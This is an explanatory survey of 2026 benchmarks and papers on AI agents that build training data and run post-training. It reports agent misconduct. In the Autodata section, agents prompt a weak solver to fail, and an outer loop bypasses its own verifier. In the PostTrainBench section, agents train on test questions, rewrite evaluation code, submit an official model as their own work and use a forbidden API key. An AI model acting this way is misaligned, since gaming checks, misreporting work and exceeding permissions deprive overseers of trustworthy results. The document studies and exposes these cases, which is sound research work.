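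Kimi-K2.6 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which probably helps a good deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at the criteria that a student had newly learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. On medical questions with a weak judge, the share of these criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected as unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

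Favoritism towards related models is probably a smaller problem here. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favor students trained on data those judges generated. Their measure of this bias averaged 23.6% when the student had imitated the judge's answers, but 5.2% when it had learned from the judge's preferences between answers. Autodata's student doesn't imitate Kimi's answers, so the lower figure is more relevant, although Li and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with a judge's marks as rewards.

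Meta also ran an experiment on mathematical and scientific problems with short, definite answers. Kimi only had to decide whether the student's answer matched the reference, which left less room for opinion. On an outside benchmark of 2,113 problems, the student's score rose from 50.43% to 51.10% with ordinary data and to 51.47% with the agent's data. That 0.37-point difference might not recur in a second training run. Many of the student's gains came from finishing within its length limit. On the validation questions that the agent had written, 945 answers changed from wrong to right, and in 55% of those cases the untrained student had hit the limit before finishing.

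### What the outside legal test repairs

Meta tested the legal student on *PRBench*, a benchmark that Kimi did not write. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had legal professionals write its 500 legal tasks, based on their work, along with rubrics for marking the answers. Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics in law and finance agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The hard half of the legal tasks are the 250 on which models scored lowest. Meta had both Kimi and GPT-5 grade the same answers.

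| Model | All tasks, GPT-5 | Hard tasks, GPT-5 | All tasks, Kimi | Hard tasks, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Student, ordinary data | 0.377 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.233 |
| Student, agent's data | 0.441 | 0.315 | 0.393 | 0.266 |
| Strong solver, no extra training | 0.404 | 0.277 | 0.358 | 0.226 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the loop makes useful data. People wrote the questions and the criteria, so the student no longer earns marks just for repeating a mistake from one of Kimi's rubrics. GPT-5 had no part in making the data or rewarding the student, and its grades showed a larger advantage for the agent's data than Kimi's did (0.064 against 0.050 on the full set), so bias in Kimi's grading can't account for the result.

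However, the loop's prompts mentioned the test. The judge's prompt told it to look for training data "targeting PRBench-legal performance", and the challenger's prompt described what PRBench questions are like and how the two solvers had scored on them. The agent's questions also became shorter, and so closer in format to PRBench's. The paper calls this incidental, but the main agent's prompt had a rule that sent back any question over 1,000 characters. None of this means that the student saw test questions, but some of its gain may come from practising for this particular test. Testing it on a legal benchmark that the prompts never mentioned would show how much.

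GPT-5 is also not a fully independent check on Kimi. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers often make the same errors. Akyürek and colleagues found that two of the three judge models they tested agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But that comparison did not include Kimi or GPT-5 as judges, and the answers being judged did not come from a student trained on rubric marks.

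A second grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out, either. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare a student model's medical answers before and after training with a strong judge. The models preferred the trained student's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained student's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained student covered more points, but its answers were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Most of the weight in those rubrics was for including something, and little was for penalising errors. PRBench's rubrics do penalise errors, which should limit this problem. Even so, when the table shows a small student beating a model a hundred times its size, the safest reading is that the student's answers satisfy more of the rubric's criteria. Lawyers would have to compare the answers without a rubric to find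 out whether the student gives better legal advice, and Meta reports no such comparison.

The legal results do nothing for the computer science result. There, Kimi wrote both tests and was the only grader.

### Improving the agent that makes the data

In the experiments so far, people wrote the prompts that tell the agent how to make data. Meta also built an outer loop, again for the computer science task, that rewrites those prompts without changing the models' weights. The loop's signal is the pass rate, which here means the share of generated questions that meet the acceptance criteria. In this experiment, those criteria were close to the looser limits.

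The outer loop keeps a collection of agent versions. In each round, it picks one, favoring high scorers, and runs it on a few training papers. Kimi reads the records, including the solvers' answers, and writes an analysis of what went wrong. A code-editing agent, also Kimi, changes the prompts accordingly. Both versions then run on validation papers, and the new one joins the collection only if it scores higher than the old one.

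The chance of picking a version as the next parent is proportional to `exp(score / 0.1)`. With scores as fractions, a version with a pass rate of 0.72 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.62. Weaker versions still have some chance, in case one of them leads to a better version.

After 233 attempted changes, 126 of which the loop accepted, the pass rate had risen from 62.1% to 79.6%. The April post reports the same counts but a rise from 12.8% to 42.4%. This looks like the same run scored differently, so the size of the gain seems to depend heavily on the scoring. The paper mentions a limit of six hours per session but does not explain why the figures differ.

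The pass rate also measures only how often the agent produces acceptable questions. Meta did not train a student on questions from the improved agent, so the experiment does not show whether students learn more from them. The loop used the 25 validation papers to decide which changes to keep, so they are not strictly a held-out test and may overstate the improvement. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents developed ways of choosing training data and kept raising the score inside their loop, but the later gains did not always carry over to questions outside it.

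The changes are easy to read. One told the challenger to ask only about insights specific to the paper, and another banned contexts that reveal the paper's solution. A third fixed the format of the rubrics, since formatting errors had been spoiling evaluations. These changes address real faults, though the first could encourage questions that depend on a paper's exact experimental numbers, a weakness the researchers had noticed elsewhere.

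The fourth change is more worrying. The outer loop removed every criterion that penalised errors, because such criteria lowered the strong solver's marks without separating the solvers better. There is some support for removing them, as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges were more biased towards their own answers on negative criteria than on positive ones. But a rubric with no penalties is an extreme case of the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, and a student could raise its reward by adding more content, whether right or wrong. The pass rate can't detect this, because no student trains inside the outer loop.

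The paper reprints the quality verifier's prompt, which tells it to reject any rubric with fewer than three negative criteria. If the outer loop started from that prompt, it must have relaxed or bypassed its own check to make this change work.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) put a firmer limit on a similar system in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis*. Their agent can rewrite its prompts, skills and workflow, but not the verifier's logic. Each new version must produce harder problems than the old one, with at least as large a share of them valid, and can raise the cost by at most half. They also trained student models on the problems. Qwen3.5-4B's average on four outside benchmarks rose from 58.4% to 62.7%, compared with 59.5% when it was trained on the best of five other datasets. None of those datasets came from the same system with its prompts,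 skills and workflow kept fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Meta's agents found at least one way to cheat. Some used the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap between the solvers without improving the question. This is reward hacking of the acceptance rule, and someone reading only the finished question and its scores would not notice it. The researchers responded by restricting the agent. In the published prompts, the main agent has to test questions through a fixed evaluation program, and the scientific version explicitly forbids it to start solvers itself. The researchers describe the problem as only partially solved and want stronger safeguards before giving the agent more freedom.

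The Autodata paper also argues against removing people from the loop completely, because training data matters so much for a model's abilities and safety. It proposes that people and agents do the research together, but its experiments don't test this. The outer loop would be a practical place to start, since its accepted changes are edits to written instructions, each of which a person could read before it takes effect.

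## RSIBench-Data and AutoDataBench: how well agents choose and write training data

Autodata's agent followed detailed instructions about what makes a question useful. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents choose and write training data with less guidance. In RSIBench-Data, Meng and colleagues had agents devise a whole training-data strategy and scored the student model trained using it. In AutoDataBench, Luo and colleagues had agents write one task at a time and scored each task before any student trained on it.

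### What the agent controls in RSIBench-Data

The student is always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a pretrained model that is not yet an assistant. Each round starts from the original model and trains it by supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab. The agent can't change the training code or the scoring.

Meng and colleagues tested four agents. Two ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, one with Opus 4.8 and the other with Sonnet 5. The other two ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and the other with GPT-5.6 Terra. Each agent ran once on each of six benchmarks, which makes 24 settings. Each run had a limit of 16 hours and $500 of spending on Tinker.

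Three of the benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has long command-line tasks, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026 is a mathematics competition. The evaluator used 100 tasks from each SWE-bench version, 100 from GPQA, and all 89 from Terminal-Bench, and it ran each of the 30 AIME problems four times.

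The agent starts with a description of the benchmark, some public example data and a diagnosis of the untrained student. It decides where to get tasks, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them. After each round it receives a selection score and transcripts of the student's attempts. It may use these to learn what the student does badly, but it may not put the evaluation tasks or their answers into the training data.

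When the agent stops, it picks one checkpoint, which the evaluator tests again to get the official score. The agent can't see official scores during the search, so it can't choose the checkpoint that got lucky in the final test. But the official test uses the same tasks as the selection tests, so it corrects for lucky attempts at those tasks but not for training data that happens to help more on them than on other tasks.

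RSIBench-Data doesn't isolate data completely, because agents also choose some training settings within limits. Opus 4.8 writes the reasoning and tool-use sequences for all four agents, so the benchmark mostly tests the data generation policy and much less the engine that writes the data. *RSIGym* (2026), a later test environment, has a track where the agent can change only the data, with the training recipe and harness fixed.

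### Most students improved, but from a low start

The table shows the official scores, in percent.

| | Untrained student | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
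| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The trained student beat the untrained one in 20 of the 24 settings, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on four benchmarks, but each setting was run only once, so the ranking of agents is not very reliable.

Some of these gains were probably easy to get. A model without post-training may fail a software task because it doesn't know how to use the tools or submit its work, and a modest number of good examples can teach it that. Meng and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which Kimi K2.6 made training data for a copy of itself that was already a capable assistant. The copy solved 33% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks before training, and none of the trained checkpoints matched that. The first to get a score reached only 8%, and the agent found that its conversion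 program had dropped the tools' replies from the training transcripts. Repairs and a different data source raised the score to 21%.

The highest score in that trial, 22%, came from a checkpoint trained on a single 39-token example, which the agent used to test whether training itself was doing harm. Training on so little should leave the model nearly unchanged, with a score close to 33%. Chance could explain the 11-point gap, but something in the set-up may also have lowered every score, regardless of the data.

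### How much of the pattern is luck

Meng and colleagues compared the selection scores within each run. In 14 of the 24 settings (58.33%), a later checkpoint beat the agent's first valid attempt. In 23 settings, the agent kept searching after its best-scoring round. Its last attempt scored below that best in 18 of those settings (78.26%) and equaled it in the other five. Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't reliably turn feedback into further improvement.

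Both percentages need comparing with what luck would produce. If a student solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical size of the random error, is

`√(p(1 − p) / n)`.

With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points for a score near 50% and 3 points for a score near 10%. The formula somewhat overstates the error when a student repeats the same tasks, because their difficulty no longer varies. Across the 12 settings on GPQA, AIME and Terminal-Bench, the selected checkpoint's official score differed from its selection score by 3.89 points on average, which is consistent with a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Sonnet 5's student on GPQA dropped from 64% in the selection test to 52% in the official one, while Opus 4.8's student on Terminal-Bench rose from five solved tasks to nine.

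Suppose an agent produces five equally good checkpoints, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average, and the next attempt will probably score lower. The first checkpoint has a one-in-five chance of scoring highest, so at least one later checkpoint will beat it 80% of the time even if the agent has learned nothing.

The runs in RSIBench-Data had between 2 and 15 valid checkpoints, with a median of 4.5. In runs of that length, a later checkpoint would beat the first by chance in about 16 to 20 of the 24 settings, or slightly fewer allowing for ties. The actual number was 14 (58.33%), which is no evidence that feedback helped.

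The 78.26% figure is even weaker evidence, because it is partly true by definition. No later attempt can exceed a run's best score, so the last one can only be lower or equal. It is more informative that only one run ended on a new best, when chance alone would give about four to eight. But the agents chose when to stop, and they have a reason to continue after a new best and to give up after several failures in a row. That could explain the low number even if the later strategies were no worse.

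The size of the gains is better evidence. On AIME, none of Sonnet 5's first eight valid checkpoints scored above 15%. The ninth scored 55% and the tenth 55.83%, and the tenth then scored 49.17% in the official test. Luck doesn't produce a 40-point jump that holds up in a second test. The gains on GPQA do look like luck. All four agents beat their first score, but the median gain was 4 points, and two of the four students ended up scoring below the untrained student.

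Feedback may not have caused even the AIME jump, since an agent trying ten different ideas without feedback might also have found a good one. DataEnvGym and *Trace2World* included comparison runs in which the teacher didn't see the student's results. RSIBench-Data has no such runs, and it doesn't retrain on the same data to measure how much the score varies.

### Why a search can stall

An agent can also stop finding improvements. In *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a single agent using GPT-5.5 revised the training data for a small student model that was learning to follow precise instructions. The agent completed 32 scored rounds in 11.5 hours. Round 9 scored best on both benchmarks, and none of the next 23 rounds beat it.

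In every round the agent had adjusted how much of each category the student trained on, a change it described with 22 different expressions, such as "reweight" and "concentrate". It never repaired a faulty example, replaced an answer or wrote a new example, although it could have done all three. Its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, also filled up with training logs and test output. The harness had to compress the history ten times, so the agent kept losing detail about what it had tried.

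He, Sun and colleagues then divided the work between a lead agent and four subagents, each of which examined a different kind of evidence: the training data, the student's failures, the training curves or the earlier rounds. Each subagent proposed one change, and the lead agent made the decision. Within 30 rounds, the best score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, was 67.10, compared with 60.60 for an agent working alone. Each score was an average over ten attempts, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In a separate comparison, adding a subagent that wrote new examples for neglected skills raised the score by 3.4 points. The same benchmark guided the search, so these scores may overstate what the student learned.

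In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about choosing data from an existing collection. Without special preparation, general coding agents matched strong published selection methods, but they needed structured guidance to do reliable research.

### What the stronger runs did, and how the records show it

In RSIBench-Data, every dataset goes through the same training and testing services, so each attempt leaves a record that links the data strategy to the resulting checkpoint and its scores and transcripts. Meng and colleagues went through these records and noted what weakness the agent had diagnosed in each attempt, where its data came from, how it had checked the data and which parts of each example the student trained on.

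In the stronger runs, the agent correctly identified what the student lacked. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol started with examples of successful repairs. In response to the student's failures, it then added examples of reviewing, checking and submitting the finished change. Selection scores rose from 3% to 8%. A version with artificial submission steps scored 7%, and one with real submissions from successful runs scored 9%. These two scores differ by only two tasks, which is too few to show which kind of example is better.

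Which parts of an example the student imitates can matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, a student trained on final actions reached a selection score of 39%, while one trained on every turn reached 8%. This 31-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the training settings also differed.

In stronger runs, agents also checked their data with methods more reliable than a model's judgment. For AIME, they kept problems on which separate solutions agreed. For the software and command-line tasks, they ran the code. In all 12 settings on GPQA, AIME and Terminal-Bench, the agent submitted a checkpoint with its highest selection score. The Terminal-Bench runs spent between $24 and $97 on further searching after reaching that score.

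More thinking by the agent may also help. Meng and colleagues ran Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified a second time, at its maximum reasoning effort, and the official score rose from 35% to 52%. The agent made one fewer attempt, but the dataset it selected had 149 training records instead of 50, and the run cost $402 instead of $182. This compares only two runs, and the larger dataset could account for much of the difference in score.

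Agents usually change several things between rounds, so the records show what changed but not which change mattered. For example, Meng and colleagues can't tell which part of Sonnet 5's new AIME strategy caused the jump. Agents' accounts of their own intentions are also unreliable. Luo and colleagues found in AutoDataBench that the behavior an agent said it was targeting was often missing from the finished task. He, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the agent's stated reason for each change and comparing the data before and after it, a method auditors could also use.

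### Judging one task at a time

AutoDataBench imitates how data teams accept or reject work. These teams judge each task before training, because a training run returns one score for a whole batch and doesn't show what any single task contributed.

The student model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it is not trained in this study. Luo and colleagues took 24 tasks from three benchmarks that cover command-line work, scientific computing and office workflows, and the student attempted each task six times. Claude Opus 5 read the transcripts and listed, for each task, about five behaviors that a new task should bring out. One example is settling a conflict between two sources by their dates, without checking whether either source says it replaces the other.

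The agent under test never sees this list. It gets the original task and the six transcripts, and has 45 minutes to write one new task, including the files it needs and a verifier, a program that checks the result. It may try out drafts on the student. The student then attempts the finished task six times, and Opus 5 reads those attempts to judge which behaviors came up. The score is

`score = gate × difficulty × quality`.

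- The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight disqualifying defects, such as a verifier that accepts wrong answers or an answer that can be found in the files. Otherwise it is 1.
- Difficulty is 1 if the student solves the task in one to four of its six attempts. Otherwise it is 0.
- Quality is the number of listed behaviors that came up, divided by 60% of the length of the list, rounded up. It can't exceed 1.

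For example, if a task's list has five behaviors, three are enough for full marks. If the student solves the task three times out of six, the task has no disqualifying defect, and two of the behaviors come up, the score is 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. If the student instead solves it all six times, difficulty is 0, and so is the score.

This difficulty rule suits reinforcement learning but is stricter than supervised fine-tuning requires, because a student model can still learn from a task it always fails if it is given a good solution to imitate.

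### Most tasks were too easy or too hard

Each agent wrote two new tasks for each of the 24 originals. A usable task here means one in the difficulty range with no disqualifying defect.

| Agent | Tasks in the difficulty range | Of those, free of defects | Average quality of usable tasks | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
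| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

No agent scored above 0.20. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks fell outside the difficulty range. The usable tasks mostly covered the right behaviors, so the agents could work out which behaviors to target but couldn't control how hard the tasks were.

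Bad luck can't explain so many misses, even with only six attempts per task. A task has an 87.5% chance of landing in the range if the student's true solve rate is 50%, but only an 11% chance if that rate is 90%. Luck does make the ranking of agents doubtful, because each score is based on 48 tasks and only 7 to 12 of them were in the range. The order also changed completely between the three benchmarks. Qwen3.8-Max came first on Terminal-Bench and scored zero on the office workflows.

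Calibrating difficulty means writing a task that a particular student can solve some of the time. In one of its successes, Kimi K3 started with a task to find an urgent customer email and post an alert about it, which the student did in all six attempts. In the new task, an engineer starting a morning shift has to read the night's alert emails and list the critical incidents that are still open. A later email may have closed an incident, so the student has to check for that before listing it. The student solved this version in two of six attempts.

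More often, the agents made mistakes that Luo and colleagues could see in the agents' working. The agents spent most of the session reading the transcripts and left adjusting the task's difficulty to the last few minutes. Some tested a draft on the student once, made a large change based on that one result, and delivered the new version untested. Others added a condition that made the task hard, then stated it explicitly in the instructions to be fair to the student, which made the task easy again. The agents also tended to add steps or tighten tolerances when the task needed a harder judgment.

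*AutoGym* (2026), which describes a system for generating agent tasks, reports a similar problem with tasks that a model writes in a single pass. Their complicated wording mostly just makes them look difficult, and models of similar ability can often solve them. Autodata's agent had time for several rounds per question because a student can answer a question much faster than it can finish a long command-line task. When one attempt takes up a large part of the 45 minutes, the agent can't run enough tests to find the right difficulty, however good its method is.

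### Near copies

The easiest way to keep a task suitably difficult is to reuse the original and change the names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote tasks for itself as the student, had the most tasks in the difficulty range, 12 of 48. Only five of those 12 were free of disqualifying defects, and it scored lowest overall.

Near copies also score well on quality, since they bring out the same behaviors as the original. In an early run, every task that covered the full list was a near copy, so Luo and colleagues ask for only 60% of the list. They also had to tighten the rule against copying, because the judge had been justifying copies as new problems of the same type, even when the only differences from the original were ten swapped nouns. A program now compares the two sets of instructions word by word, and the judge must reject a task if every difference is a renaming.

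Overlapping text alone doesn't disqualify a task. One task by GLM-5.3 shared 62% of its instructions with the original and still passed, because the solver had to do new work, including date arithmetic and combining figures from two sources.

### Four times as much time

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with Kimi K3, giving it 180 minutes per task instead of 45. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, with gains on all three benchmarks. About 60% of its tasks were usable, up from 19%. None of the tasks in the difficulty range had a disqualifying defect, so the agent had not improved by copying.

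The longer runs also used the agent's maximum reasoning effort, while the shorter ones used the default, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from the effect of effort. Luo and colleagues treat it as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size. More time plausibly helped by letting the agent test drafts on the student, because difficulty is hard to predict by reasoning.

The cost per usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62, and the time per usable task fell slightly, from 244 minutes to 230. The agent spent longer on each task but wasted fewer of them. These costs leave out the student's attempts. If the agent spent the extra time on more of these attempts, the full cost of a usable task rose by more than $0.74.

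### What each test leaves out

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best student on four of the six benchmarks in RSIBench-Data, but only about one in five of its tasks in AutoDataBench was usable. These results are compatible because an agent in RSIBench-Data can generate far more data than it needs, discard what fails a check and try again with a different dataset, and Opus 4.8 writes the worked solutions. In AutoDataBench, the agent delivers only one task and has to build all of it.

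A good score in RSIBench-Data shows that a strategy worked for one student on one set of tasks, but not that the individual examples were sound. A dataset with many useless examples could still score well. AutoDataBench judges individual tasks by reasonable criteria, but nobody has trained a student on the accepted tasks to find out whether they teach more than the rejected ones. Luo and colleagues name this as the main untested assumption. Its quality judgments also depend heavily on Opus 5, which writes the list of behaviors and checks whether they occurred.

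### Newer models

Stronger agents than the ones in these tests are now available, and newer models have taken related tests that include choosing data. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) presented results from the data company Scale on 45 AI research tasks, some about training data. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent's result is the share of the gap between them that it closes on a hidden test. Over three attempts at every task, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, and GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%. Yi and Gosai describe agents that stopped too early or tested the wrong ideas, which is similar to the trouble in RSIBench-Data. However, the averages cover ten areas of research, so they don't measure data work alone.

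*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison in a task about mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The agent has 12 hours to prepare a small Llama model for a fixed round of reinforcement learning. It is given about 700 billion tokens of public text, far more than it can use. The score is the model's average accuracy after that round on three tests of mathematics, code and science. The agent doesn't know which tests these are, so it can't fit its data to their questions, as an agent in RSIBench-Data could.

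| Who prepared the model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.319 |
| Opus 5 | 0.201 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.178 |
| Published recipe by human researchers | 0.175 |
| Equal shares of all 15 datasets | 0.117 |
| No mid-training | 0.095 |

Opus 5.5 did far better than the human recipe, and it took 97% of its training text from datasets of step-by-step reasoning. Of the 11 agents, five did worse than mixing all the datasets equally, and four of those did worse than no mid-training at all. Those five trained on the least text, at most 2 billion tokens, while the others used between 5.9 and 13.2 billion. Agents in this task also chose the training method and built much of the software, so a poor result could come from slow code as easily as from badly chosen data.

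## PostTrainBench: agents that run the whole of post-training, and how they cheat

RSIBench-Data and AutoDataBench leave agents little to decide beyond the data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents do the training as well. Each agent received a base model without any post-training, a target test, one Nvidia H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It got no starter code, data or suggested settings. It had to find or write the data, choose a training method, run the training and submit one finished model, without asking a person anything. Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests made 28 combinations.

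The rules banned training on the test's questions or answers, changing the evaluation script, and fine-tuning or submitting any model other than the assigned one. But agents could run the evaluation script, which scored the model on the test questions, as often as they liked. PostTrainBench has no held-out test in the strict sense, because even an agent that follows every rule picks its final model using the questions that decide its score.

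### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before training the model, the agent tested it on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for programming data and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. To keep test questions out of the training data, the script dropped any example that defined a function with the same name as one in HumanEval.

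The agent started training on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. The command timed out after almost six, with 38% of the training done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the training finished. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing from the model's folder. The agent identified and downloaded the file, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. In the last 48 minutes, the agent trained on 30,000 examples and raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Opus 4.5.

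Every agent Rank and colleagues tested relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of fine-tuning. Many agents stopped well before their ten-hour limit.

### Scores at launch and since

The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of test *i* is proportional to

`1 / (official_i − base_i)`,

where base_i is the average score of the four base models and official_i is the average of the versions that their developers post-trained. Tests on which official post-training gains little therefore count for more. AIME, for example, has three times the weight of BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a software function with exactly the right arguments.

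At launch in March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the official models 51.1%. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, so Rank and colleagues also tested them with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. This raised their score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat this method by 5.1 points, but BFCL alone contributed 5.5. On the other six tests combined, the models Opus 4.6 had spent ten hours training scored slightly lower than the base models with worked examples.

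Scores have risen quickly since then. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official results for version 1.1, which include 33.84% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.96% for Kimi K3. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a slightly lower 32.90% for Opus 4.8 and 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest score in its comparison of general coding agents. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than any of these models, so the best current score is probably higher.

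| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models with examples | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 22.7% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.5% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 18.4% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.6% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
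| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.4% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 9.0% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the base models given examples on all seven tests, so its training did more than fix the format of their answers. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but thought getting near 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods. About 60% of the remaining gap comes from AIME and ArenaHard, which fits that expectation.

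### Training for one test and training for general use

Even at launch, agents beat official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's post-trained version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, compared with 84% for the official model. Rank and colleagues also count 33% against 31% on GPQA as a win, but with 448 questions, a two-point difference could easily be luck.

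These wins are weak evidence that an agent could replace the people who post-train models. The agent's model only has to call functions, and nobody tested what else it could still do, whereas Google's model has to hold conversations, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. The overall scores have the same problem, because each official model takes all seven tests, while the agent trains a separate copy of the base model for each test. The agents do have far less computing power, though, since official post-training can use thousands of GPU hours.

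*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) makes the task more realistic by having agents train one model for the highest average across six of the seven tests. Any loss in mathematics therefore counts against a gain in function calling. The model could still get worse at anything the six tests don't cover.

### Test questions, borrowed models and an API key

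In early trials with simpler prompts, a Codex agent rewrote part of the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues responded with stricter rules and a language-model judge that looks for cheating. The agents often repeated the rules while working and usually followed them. But when the researchers tested more agents, the judge flagged 23 violations by five of them. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, and eight of those flags were on HumanEval.

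Agents trained on test material in several ways, some much more obvious than others:

- **Copying the test.** MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. A comment in its code gave the purpose as overfitting to GPQA.
- **Hiding questions among synthetic examples.** Opus 4.6 pasted BFCL questions with their answers into a data script and labelled them as exact samples. In another case it added "_custom" to the names of the test's functions but left the logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged.
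- **Writing data around the test.** Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions the student had failed and wrote examples for those failures. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's marking criteria and wrote data to match.
- **Using a contaminated dataset.** Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

Teachers in DataEnvGym and RSIBench-Data also write data around the student's failures. This becomes a problem when the failures come from the questions in the final test, and PostTrainBench gives agents no other questions to learn from. An agent could also use a contaminated dataset without knowing it. Some direct copying may even have been a mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on BFCL's test questions for three of the four base models, but the public copy of BFCL labels those questions "train".

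Other cases are harder to excuse. After repeatedly failing to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained version as its own work and acknowledged this in a code comment.

The API key was on the machine because the evaluation script used an OpenAI model to grade creative writing and medical answers. A notice in the script banned any other use. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate data with the key. The models it was training then produced garbled text for hours. Around the seventh hour, it used the key to have GPT-4o mini write training examples. Rank and colleagues think the notice had probably dropped out of the agent's context window by then. This was the only such case they found after adding the notice.

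PostTrainBench also suggests that more capable agents cheat more, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 cheated and scored only about 10%.

### What the judge could see

The judge was also an agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex. After each run it read the code and separately judged whether the agent had trained on test data and whether it had used a forbidden model. Its instructions were to treat unclear overlap with the test as a violation. If it found cheating, the run received the base model's score.

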